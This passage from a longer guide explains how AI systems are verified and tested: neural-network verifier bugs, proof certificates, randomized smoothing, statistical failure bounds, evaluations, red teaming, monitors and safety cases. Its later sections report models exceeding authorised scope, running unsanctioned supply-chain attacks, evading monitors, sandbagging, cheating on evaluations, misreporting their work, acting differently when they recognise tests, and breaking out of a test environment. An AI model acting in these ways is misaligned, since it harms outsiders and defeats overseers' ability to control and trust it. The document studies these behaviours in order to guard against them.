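The most serious bug appeared in a separate test that allowed slightly more change than the calculated limit, so the property was false. One verifier still returned "holds". A robustness property usually fails if any of several wrong classes can score higher than the right one. Suppose the right class is "stop" and the verifier checks "yield" first and "speed limit" second. If "yield" can score higher than "stop" but "speed limit" cannot, the result should be "violated". This verifier returned only the result of its last check, which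 in this example is "holds". Its developers accepted a fix, but the paper doesn't name the tool because the paper was under anonymous review.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier that returns "holds" can also write out its proof, usually called a certificate, so that the result can be checked. For the small network, a certificate could list the three cases of the earlier proof and the facts to add in each. In the first case, where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the triangle for h2 gives y ≤ (x1 - x2 + 2)/2, and adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of -x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

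The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the triangle in the first case and the sums are correct. It can use exact fractions, and it doesn't need information about how the verifier chose the cases. A checker like this would have caught the verifier that returned only its last result, because the certificate would have lacked a valid proof that "yield" cannot win.

The main drawback of certificates is their size. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for property 1 of the aircraft networks, so certificates for those proofs would have had to cover at least that many cases. Each case can use facts about hundreds of units, so the total could reach hundreds of millions of numbers. Fast verifiers also round, so some of their bounds may fail an exact check by a tiny amount, and the verifier must then redo those cases more carefully.

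Developers must add proof-writing code for every technique their tool uses. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to a specific base verifier, so they cannot check most other tools. A certificate applies to the network's function computed in exact arithmetic, so it gives no protection against rounding in the deployed network.

### Proofs with unchecked parts

Proof tools let people postpone parts of a proof. In F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs, a developer can mark a statement or a whole module as "admitted", and F* accepts it without checking. This is useful while a large proof is unfinished, but everything that relies on the admitted part depends on its author having got it right.

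A dispute in February 2026 over libcrux, a cryptography library from the company Cryspen, shows how a proof can fail to describe the running system. The library consists of ordinary programs, but the claim that it is verified has the same form as the claim that a neural network is verified. Cryspen writes the code in Rust, translates it into F* with a tool called hax, and proves that it meets a specification. One of the library's algorithms is ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

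On 5 February, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" (Bhargavan 2026, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*). In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is Cryspen), Symbolic Software then described three errors in the specification and proofs of ML-KEM.

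One of them is a rounding constant. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program can add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. ML-KEM divides by 3,329 when it compresses a number and by a power of two when it decompresses one. In both cases, the specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down. For one-bit numbers, decompression divides by 2, so 0 becomes (0 + 1,664)/2 = 832 when it should stay 0.

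The running code used the right constant, so it did not match the specification. An attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the error. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the build settings admitted the module that connects the two, while the project's documentation listed that module as fully verified. Another admitted module contained the false statement that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit.

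Bhargavan's post came before this list and doesn't address it, but it explains what Cryspen claims. Bhargavan writes that libcrux is a pre-release library, that only some modules are verified, and the repository documents which ones. Users also have to trust F*, hax, the compiler and the unverified code, all of which still need review and testing. Bhargavan adds that Cryspen re-runs the proofs before accepting any change to the code.

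Both Symbolic Software and Bhargavan are interested parties. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and says that Cryspen blocked its account, and according to Symbolic Software, Bhargavan wrote the faulty specification. Readers can confirm the wrong constant without trusting either of them by comparing the quoted line with the published standard. The two accounts of the proof runs may be compatible, because a run that admits a module (accepts it without proof) still finishes without an error.

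The errors in the specification did not make the running code wrong, and the bugs that affected users were elsewhere. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Kobeissi, who made the criticism, counts thirteen bugs, nine of them in unverified code. One of those nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Bhargavan had a similar experience with HACL*, an older verified library with 245,000 lines of F*. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in specifications, but users more often found bugs in a small amount of unverified connecting code.

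Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. This suggests that some unchecked parts are normal in large projects, and that the harm comes from a label that hides them.

### What "this network is verified" leaves open

Suppose a manufacturer claims to have verified that its robot's speed controller, a small neural network, never exceeds 2.5 metres per second. If the manufacturer trained the network itself and proved a maximum of 2, ordinary rounding is very unlikely to push the speed above 2.5. If the margin were a millionth, or if the weights came from an untrusted supplier, the claim would apply only to the network computed without rounding, and someone would still have to analyse the arithmetic on the robot's own processor.

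If the verifier had a bug, the controller might still respect the limit, but the proof would no longer be a reason to believe that it does. A checked certificate would restore that reason, and a second verifier that shares no code with the first would partly restore it.

A proof with an admitted step shows only that the controller respects the limit if the admitted statement is true. A manufacturer can honestly make this conditional claim if it lists the admitted statements so that a buyer can have them checked.

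## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Random sampling can support guarantees about networks that are far too large for the proofs described so far. These guarantees come with a probability, and a claim such as "99.9% safe" can mean two very different things:

- The property holds for every input in a stated set, and the procedure that established this is wrong at most once in 1,000 runs.
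- The property fails on at most one input in 1,000.

As the network with the spike showed, a low failure rate doesn't protect against an attacker who knows an input that fails.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees about every small change to an input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds noise to each, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common class. The noise in each input value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

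Suppose f returns "stop sign" for a share p > 1/2 of all possible noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves x by a distance d, the copies move too, and some may land where f returns another class. Those places are unknown, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement. Cohen and colleagues show that in this arrangement, a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move separates "stop sign" from every other class. Only the distance to the boundary then matters, which reduces a problem with thousands of inputs to one dimension.

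Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x, and after the attacker's move "stop sign" still gets a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - d/σ)

This is more than 1/2 whenever d is less than

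R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64, so no change to the input smaller than 0.64 can alter the class that g returns. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value, not the largest single change.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on p for that class. The bound is too high with probability at most 0.001. If it exceeds 1/2, they use it in place of p. Otherwise, the procedure abstains. The only randomness is in the noise drawn during certification, which an attacker can't control.

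### What smoothing achieved on photographs

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be any size. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method anyone had made work on full-size photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues report that g classified 49% of test photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, 37% with a radius of at least 1, and 12% with a radius of at least 3. Larger radii need more noise, which hides detail, so the accuracy of g on unaltered photographs fell from 67% to 57% and then 44%.

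These radii are small. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows 1,000 of the values to change by about 8/255 each. Changing all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet picture by 1/255 moves it a distance of about 1.5, which is outside a radius of 0.5.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. The 2019 results list 19% at a radius of 2 for σ = 0.5, which appears to be an error because the largest possible radius with 100,000 copies at that noise level is 1.9. The 19% probably belongs to a higher noise level.

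Later work mostly improves f. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses an image-generating model to remove noise before an existing classifier classifies the picture. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as f. The existing classifier is right on 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares several methods on handwritten digits. With σ = 0.25, plain smoothing certified 69% of the digits at a radius of 0.75, while SmoothMix, a method with better training, certified 96.9%. Neither certified any digits at a radius of 1, which is above the cap.

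### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, not f. For example, f might return "too fast" or "within the limit" according to the output of the network with the spike, which breaks the speed limit of 2.5 at x1 = 0.3335. With σ = 0.1, at most 0.4% of the noisy copies around x1 = 0.3335 and x2 = 0 fall inside the spike, so smoothing returns "within the limit" with a certified radius of at least 0.26. That is correct for g, but a robot that runs the original network at this input still gets a speed of 3.67.

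The guarantee therefore requires running g, which runs f many times for each answer. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Prediction without certification took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but g then abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force g to abstain by moving an image to a point where two classes are nearly tied. Such an abstention matters less for a robot that can stop when it has no answer than for an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight.

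Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change larger than R, some classifier has the same shares of votes around x but gives a different answer after the change. Justifying a larger radius would therefore require knowing more about f than these vote shares.

### Counting clean tests

Bounding a failure rate takes nothing more than independent random tests. If a system fails on a share q of inputs, the probability that n tests all pass is (1 - q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives

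q = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, one can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, at most one series of n tests in 20 would produce no failures.

After 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests. For the self-driving car that covered a million miles without an intervention, the same rule gives a bound of three failures per million miles, with 95% confidence. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives the bound for any number of failures.

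Random tests can easily miss a false claim, as the small network shows. Its output reaches 2, so the claim "y is never above 1.99" is false, but it fails only near the edge x1 = 1, on about 0.25% of the square of permitted inputs. The probability that 100 random tests all miss this region is 0.9975^100, or about 78%, and for 1,000 tests it is still about 8%. A verifier finds the counterexample x1 = 1, x2 = 0 almost at once. The network with the spike breaks its speed limit on at most one input in 2,000, so it has at least a 22% chance of passing 3,000 random tests.

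### Failure rates of language models

The same counting works for a model of any size. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The tester states the requirement as a probability, for example that a response to a prompt from some harmful collection is safe with probability at least 0.99. The tester then draws independent prompts, counts the safe responses and computes the Clopper-Pearson interval. In this example, 300 safe responses out of 300 are just enough to establish the requirement at 95% confidence.

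A judge, usually a language model, has to decide which responses are safe. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) contrasts this with a coin toss, where the outcome is directly visible. If the judge overlooks half of the harmful responses, 3,000 apparently clean tests only support an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of harmful responses.

Choosing among candidates weakens the bound too. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks missed by each version of a guardrail, a model instructed to block malicious inputs. With enough versions, a poor one may pass by luck. Dividing the permitted probability that the bound is wrong by the number of versions corrects for this. For 20 versions, the bound after m attacks without a miss rises from 3/m to 6/m. Similarly, a developer who fixes the failures found by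 a test needs fresh prompts to test the repaired model, because that model was chosen to pass the original test.

### Making rare failures easier to find

Plain sampling needs many runs when failures are rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly ten million runs.

Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed by testing suspicious inputs more often and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a tester of the network with the spike draws half of all inputs from the strip between x1 = 0.333 and x1 = 0.334. Those inputs then appear about 1,000 times as often as they normally would, so the tester counts each failure there as a thousandth of a failure, which keeps the estimate right on average.

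But the tester has to know where to look. Kim and colleagues had a program learn this from earlier failures. They used school mathematics problems with names and numbers that can vary, and found that failures cluster. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In the best case, their method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. It also distinguished two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the program cannot learn until a failure has occurred, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures.

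Language models add a second source of chance, because the same prompt can produce different responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

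Some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes, because repeated sampling gives even very rare mistakes many chances to occur. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to about 63% of the requests even if the model never complied. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes.

One way to reduce the number of runs is to alter the model's internal values so that it complies more readily, then weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It was checked only for probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 responses, so its much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, are unconfirmed.

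Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need no access to a model's internals. They estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the estimate took four stages:

1. Of 1,000 random prompts, the top tenth produced more than 878 tokens.
2. Among variations on those prompts, the top tenth produced more than 1,719.
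3. Among variations on those, the top tenth produced more than 8,118.
4. In the last group, about a third reached 20,000.

Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 by about a third gives a probability of roughly 0.03%. This estimate took 3,700 runs, and plain sampling with the same number of runs would have found about one such response. The probability for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, although the two models ran with different reasoning settings.

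### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A forecast can cover failures that no one has yet observed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, measures the probability that each test prompt produces a forbidden response. Even a prompt that the model refuses nearly every time has some chance of producing one, and a test that records only whether the model refused loses this information.

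The highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the top 1% of 1,000 prompts succeed with a probability of at least 10^-6, and the top 0.1% with at least 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompts are ten times rarer. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will succeed about 0.2% of the time and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Its form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random numbers.

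They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole responses. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

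These forecasts are useful warnings, but they are not bounds. Unlike the rule of three, which holds whatever the failures look like, they assume that the pattern continues beyond the data. A single prompt of an unusual type, like the spike in the small network, would violate that assumption. Jones and colleagues tested deployments only up to about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, and they also assumed that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

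### When use differs from the tests

All these failure rates assume that inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the tested rate. For example, a bound of 0.1% becomes 1% if users send the inputs that cause failures ten times as often. If users send inputs that the tests could never have included, no such c exists, and the tests give no bound.

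The difference can be large. Eshra and colleagues built random prompts from the vocabularies of different language models. For one Nemotron model, the choice of vocabulary alone moved the estimated probability of an overlong response from 0.9% to 54.5%. They therefore offer their figures for comparing models, not for estimating what users will see. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies systems that answer only when a model reports enough confidence. When thresholds chosen to keep the error rate below 20% on school science questions were applied to questions that invite common misconceptions, the error rate reached about 50% for two of five models.

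Rewording a request can have a similar effect. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without designing the paraphrases to trick the target model. They estimated that Phi-4 complied with a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million times, but complied with one paraphrase of it 19% of the time.

OpenAI has tried to make the tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next reply, which also makes it harder for the new model to recognise a test. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also cover, predictions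 from the simulation were correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from those prompts.

The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It predicted 1.7 cases of a misbehaviour called "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, such as its tools, so a test that uses real prompts can still be unrealistic.

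A certificate can also become invalid when the model or its use changes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of models that check other models' responses. The bound holds only if the weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the method of choosing tokens and the mix of user prompts stay the same as during certification. A new version of the model therefore needs a new certificate.

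The assumption that tests are independent may not hold for the steps of an AI agent's task. If each step fails 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step task fails about 10% of the time. But an agent that stores a wrong fact at step 3 may act on it at every later step. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) restricts its formulas to separate tasks for this reason. For agents, it is safer to count each whole task as one test, although each test then takes much longer to run.

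### When an attacker chooses

The rule of three helps an attacker who can try a prompt many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, then at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds with probability 95%. Running 3,000 tests without a failure therefore shows only that such an attacker will probably need about that many attempts, and an attacker who finds a better prompt needs fewer.

Smoothing's guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius, but even shifting the photograph by one pixel can exceed that radius. The 49% on ImageNet is an ordinary failure-rate claim, estimated from 500 photographs. For photographs taken in fog, the share that g can certify correctly may be much lower, even though each run still has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of issuing a wrong certificate.

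## Tests, evaluations and safety cases

Nobody has proved that a large language model stays within its authorised scope, so the case for releasing one rests on informal verification. Developers and government institutes run evaluations, search for ways to make the model fail (red teaming), and test the detectors that monitor it in use. A safety case combines the results into one argument.

### Attacks in a simulation

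The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results in September 2026. AISI gave the model a simulated security test and told it which systems were in scope. It then counted the runs in which the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) outside that scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

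These percentages describe one set of scenarios, and most security work may offer far fewer opportunities for such an attack. They also reflect both willingness and skill, because a run counts only if the model completes the attack. Greater skill could therefore explain part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%, but probably not all of it, since Astra also had a higher rate of unsanctioned activity in general, including creating fake identities to deceive developers and arguing from fake accounts against accurate security reviews.

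Astra might also have misread its instructions, so AISI rewrote them to put only listed, local parts of the environment in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Whether such an attack violates the specification depends on whether the reply counts as authorisation, which a written list of permitted actions and targets would have settled in advance.

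### Two rankings of the same models

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Both results can be right. Most everyday coding tasks contain nothing that would lead a model to attack anyone, so a model's average over those tasks can improve even as it becomes more dangerous in rare situations. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a company worried about deleted files, and AISI's to one worried about attacks on outsiders. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

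OpenAI's tests also led it to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

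A developer who compares a model with its predecessor doesn't have to decide how much misbehaviour is acceptable. Doing worse on a well-designed test is a good reason to hold the new model back, even if nobody can predict how often it would misbehave in use. But doing no worse than GPT-6 Astra is a low standard for a model with access to the internet, given AISI's results.

Evaluations can also miss a type of failure altogether. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long tasks that a limited group of employees had been using. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring access.

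### What a model can do

Some evaluations measure what a model can do if it tries, because a model that cannot cause some harm is safe in that respect whatever it tends to do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished.

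Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, but only for this network and starting point. A setup error placed both Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any login credentials. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

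AISI describes the results as a minimum, since the models may be capable of more than they showed. That possibility also weakens any argument that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so Sol might do better with a higher limit. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra was able to sandbag without detection when OpenAI pushed it to do so.

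In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the goal by exploiting a flaw in the test, its score overstates the skill being tested, but the cheating is still evidence of how the model behaves.

### Searching for failures

Ordinary evaluations use a fixed set of prompts, whereas red teamers change theirs in response to what the model does. Red teaming is therefore better at finding rare failures, but its failure rates can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter those failures.

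OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that had worked against older models. Half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. If Astra had learned only to refuse the training attacker's prompts, it should have done worse on that half. OpenAI also ran attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted Astra as passing for n attempts only if it avoided unsafe assistance in all n. This standard reflects the risk from a determined attacker much better than an average does.

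OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, up from 96.23%. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 100 of them has about a 19% chance of at least one success even at the higher rate, compared with about 98% at the earlier rate.

When a red team finds no successful attacks, the result is evidence only about attackers with similar skill, time and access. A better method can still succeed against the same model. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces attacks that work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

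OpenAI also red-teams the environments that contain its models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of OpenAI's strongest models trying to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. These attackers are about as skilled as the models the barriers must contain, so withstanding them is stronger evidence of security than withstanding human testers alone. The result becomes outdated as soon as OpenAI trains a more capable model.

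### Testing the detectors

A developer can accept some risk that a model will behave badly if the developer can detect the behaviour and stop it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. If the model has likely violated a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the monitored models' use of computing power.

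A detector has a detection rate, the share of violations it catches, and a false alarm rate, the share of harmless tasks it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of violations and flags 0.1% of harmless tasks. If 10 tasks in a million involve a violation, the detector catches 9 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. A second stage therefore has to sort the alerts, and engineers who tune the detector to reduce false alarms must check that it does not also miss more violations.

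The first rate is hard to measure because real violations are rare. Testers therefore plant violations, or instruct a model to misbehave and hide it. In such tests, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Astra is also less likely than Sol to write incriminating details in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

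If Astra evades the monitor when instructed to, the test shows that the monitor will not reliably stop a model that tries to evade it. The result is no evidence that Astra would try to do so without the instruction. If the monitor catches the planted violations, the test shows that it catches violations like those, but a model's own violations may look different.

### When a model recognises a test

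All of this evidence is weaker if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and models often have enough clues to recognise one. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent it had confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often models take "covert actions", which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for their task. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against such actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

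The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests better.

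A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let v be the rate of covert actions when o3 does not recognise a test, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, the measured rate m is

m = (1 - r)·v

With m = 0.4% and r = 50%, v is 0.8%, so the training still helped a great deal. With r = 90%, v is 4%. Recognition could explain the whole fall from 13% only if o3 recognised about 97% of the tests after training and none before. That seems unlikely, but the true rate in ordinary use could easily be several times the measured one.

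The researchers also gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5 and then applied the safety training. The training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back, so the model could pass a normal test and still have the goal.

Estimating r is difficult. OpenAI counts how often Astra's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, but this count misses cases where the model recognises a test without writing that it has. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) uses transcripts from real use and from the evaluations in current system cards to measure how reliably a model tells the two apart. Without the transcripts from real use, a model that labelled everything a test would get a perfect score. The benchmark also measures which evaluations are easiest to recognise, so that developers know which results to trust least.

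Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI names this as the main limitation of its Astra results, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated might attack more freely. Recent incidents make it hard to dismiss the results for that reason. In July 2026, agents that had broken out of one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine learning models. AISI also found that agents in a routine evaluation had acted against real people and organisations, behaviour it calls "possible, sustained, and new". Those agents may have believed that the targets were simulated, but that would not have reduced the effect on the people involved.

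OpenAI's replays of real conversations reduce this problem, but they help less with rare and dangerous situations, because developers have few real examples to replay.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has three parts: a claim about a system, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. AISI's definition limits the claim to a particular training or deployment context. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already use such arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, distinguishes four arguments that a developer could make for an advanced AI system:

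- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: outside measures such as monitoring would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks, with tests like Zero Energy supplying the evidence. Astra succeeded on that test, so OpenAI can't make this argument for it and has to rely on control and trustworthiness. Anthropic's 2024 safety case sketches consider a similar situation, in which a developer can't rule out that its model has dangerous capabilities or that it can sandbag tests and undermine monitoring.

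Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent for a million tasks a year. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent takes at most 10 unnoticed out-of-scope actions a year. |
| Argument | It attempts at most 100 such actions a year, and the monitor misses at most one in ten. |
| Evidence on attempts | In 30,000 test tasks the agent attempted none, so by the rule of three the rate is below 1 in 10,000. |
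| Evidence on the monitor | Testers planted 100 out-of-scope actions and the monitor caught 95, which supports a miss rate of at most about 10%. |

Each bound has 95% confidence, so both are right with at least 90% confidence. Tests cannot determine whether 10 unnoticed actions a year are acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable.

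The weakest premise is that the agent behaves in use as it does in tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, the 30,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 3,000 would, and the bound rises to 1,000 attempts a year. If it also makes attempts only when the monitor is likely to miss them, the miss rate for planted actions doesn't predict the miss rate for real attempts. Nearly all 1,000 attempts could then go unnoticed, which is 100 times the number in the claim.

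More tests of the same kind would make the first bound look better without strengthening the evidence for this premise. The company would do better to measure how often the agent recognises tests, or to remove its access to anything it could seriously damage.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, but not the model's use after training. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should review training tasks so that the model earns no reward for cheating, stop training if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit, and keep tamper-proof records of its actions.

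Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among these managers. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thinks the list is good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is sensible because an attempt shows what the model tends to do, which the safeguard's success can hide.

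Most of these guidelines state what the developer should do. A developer could follow every one and still lack an argument that the remaining risk is small. Reviewing training tasks, for example, reduces cheating only to the extent that reviewers can spot the tasks that reward it.

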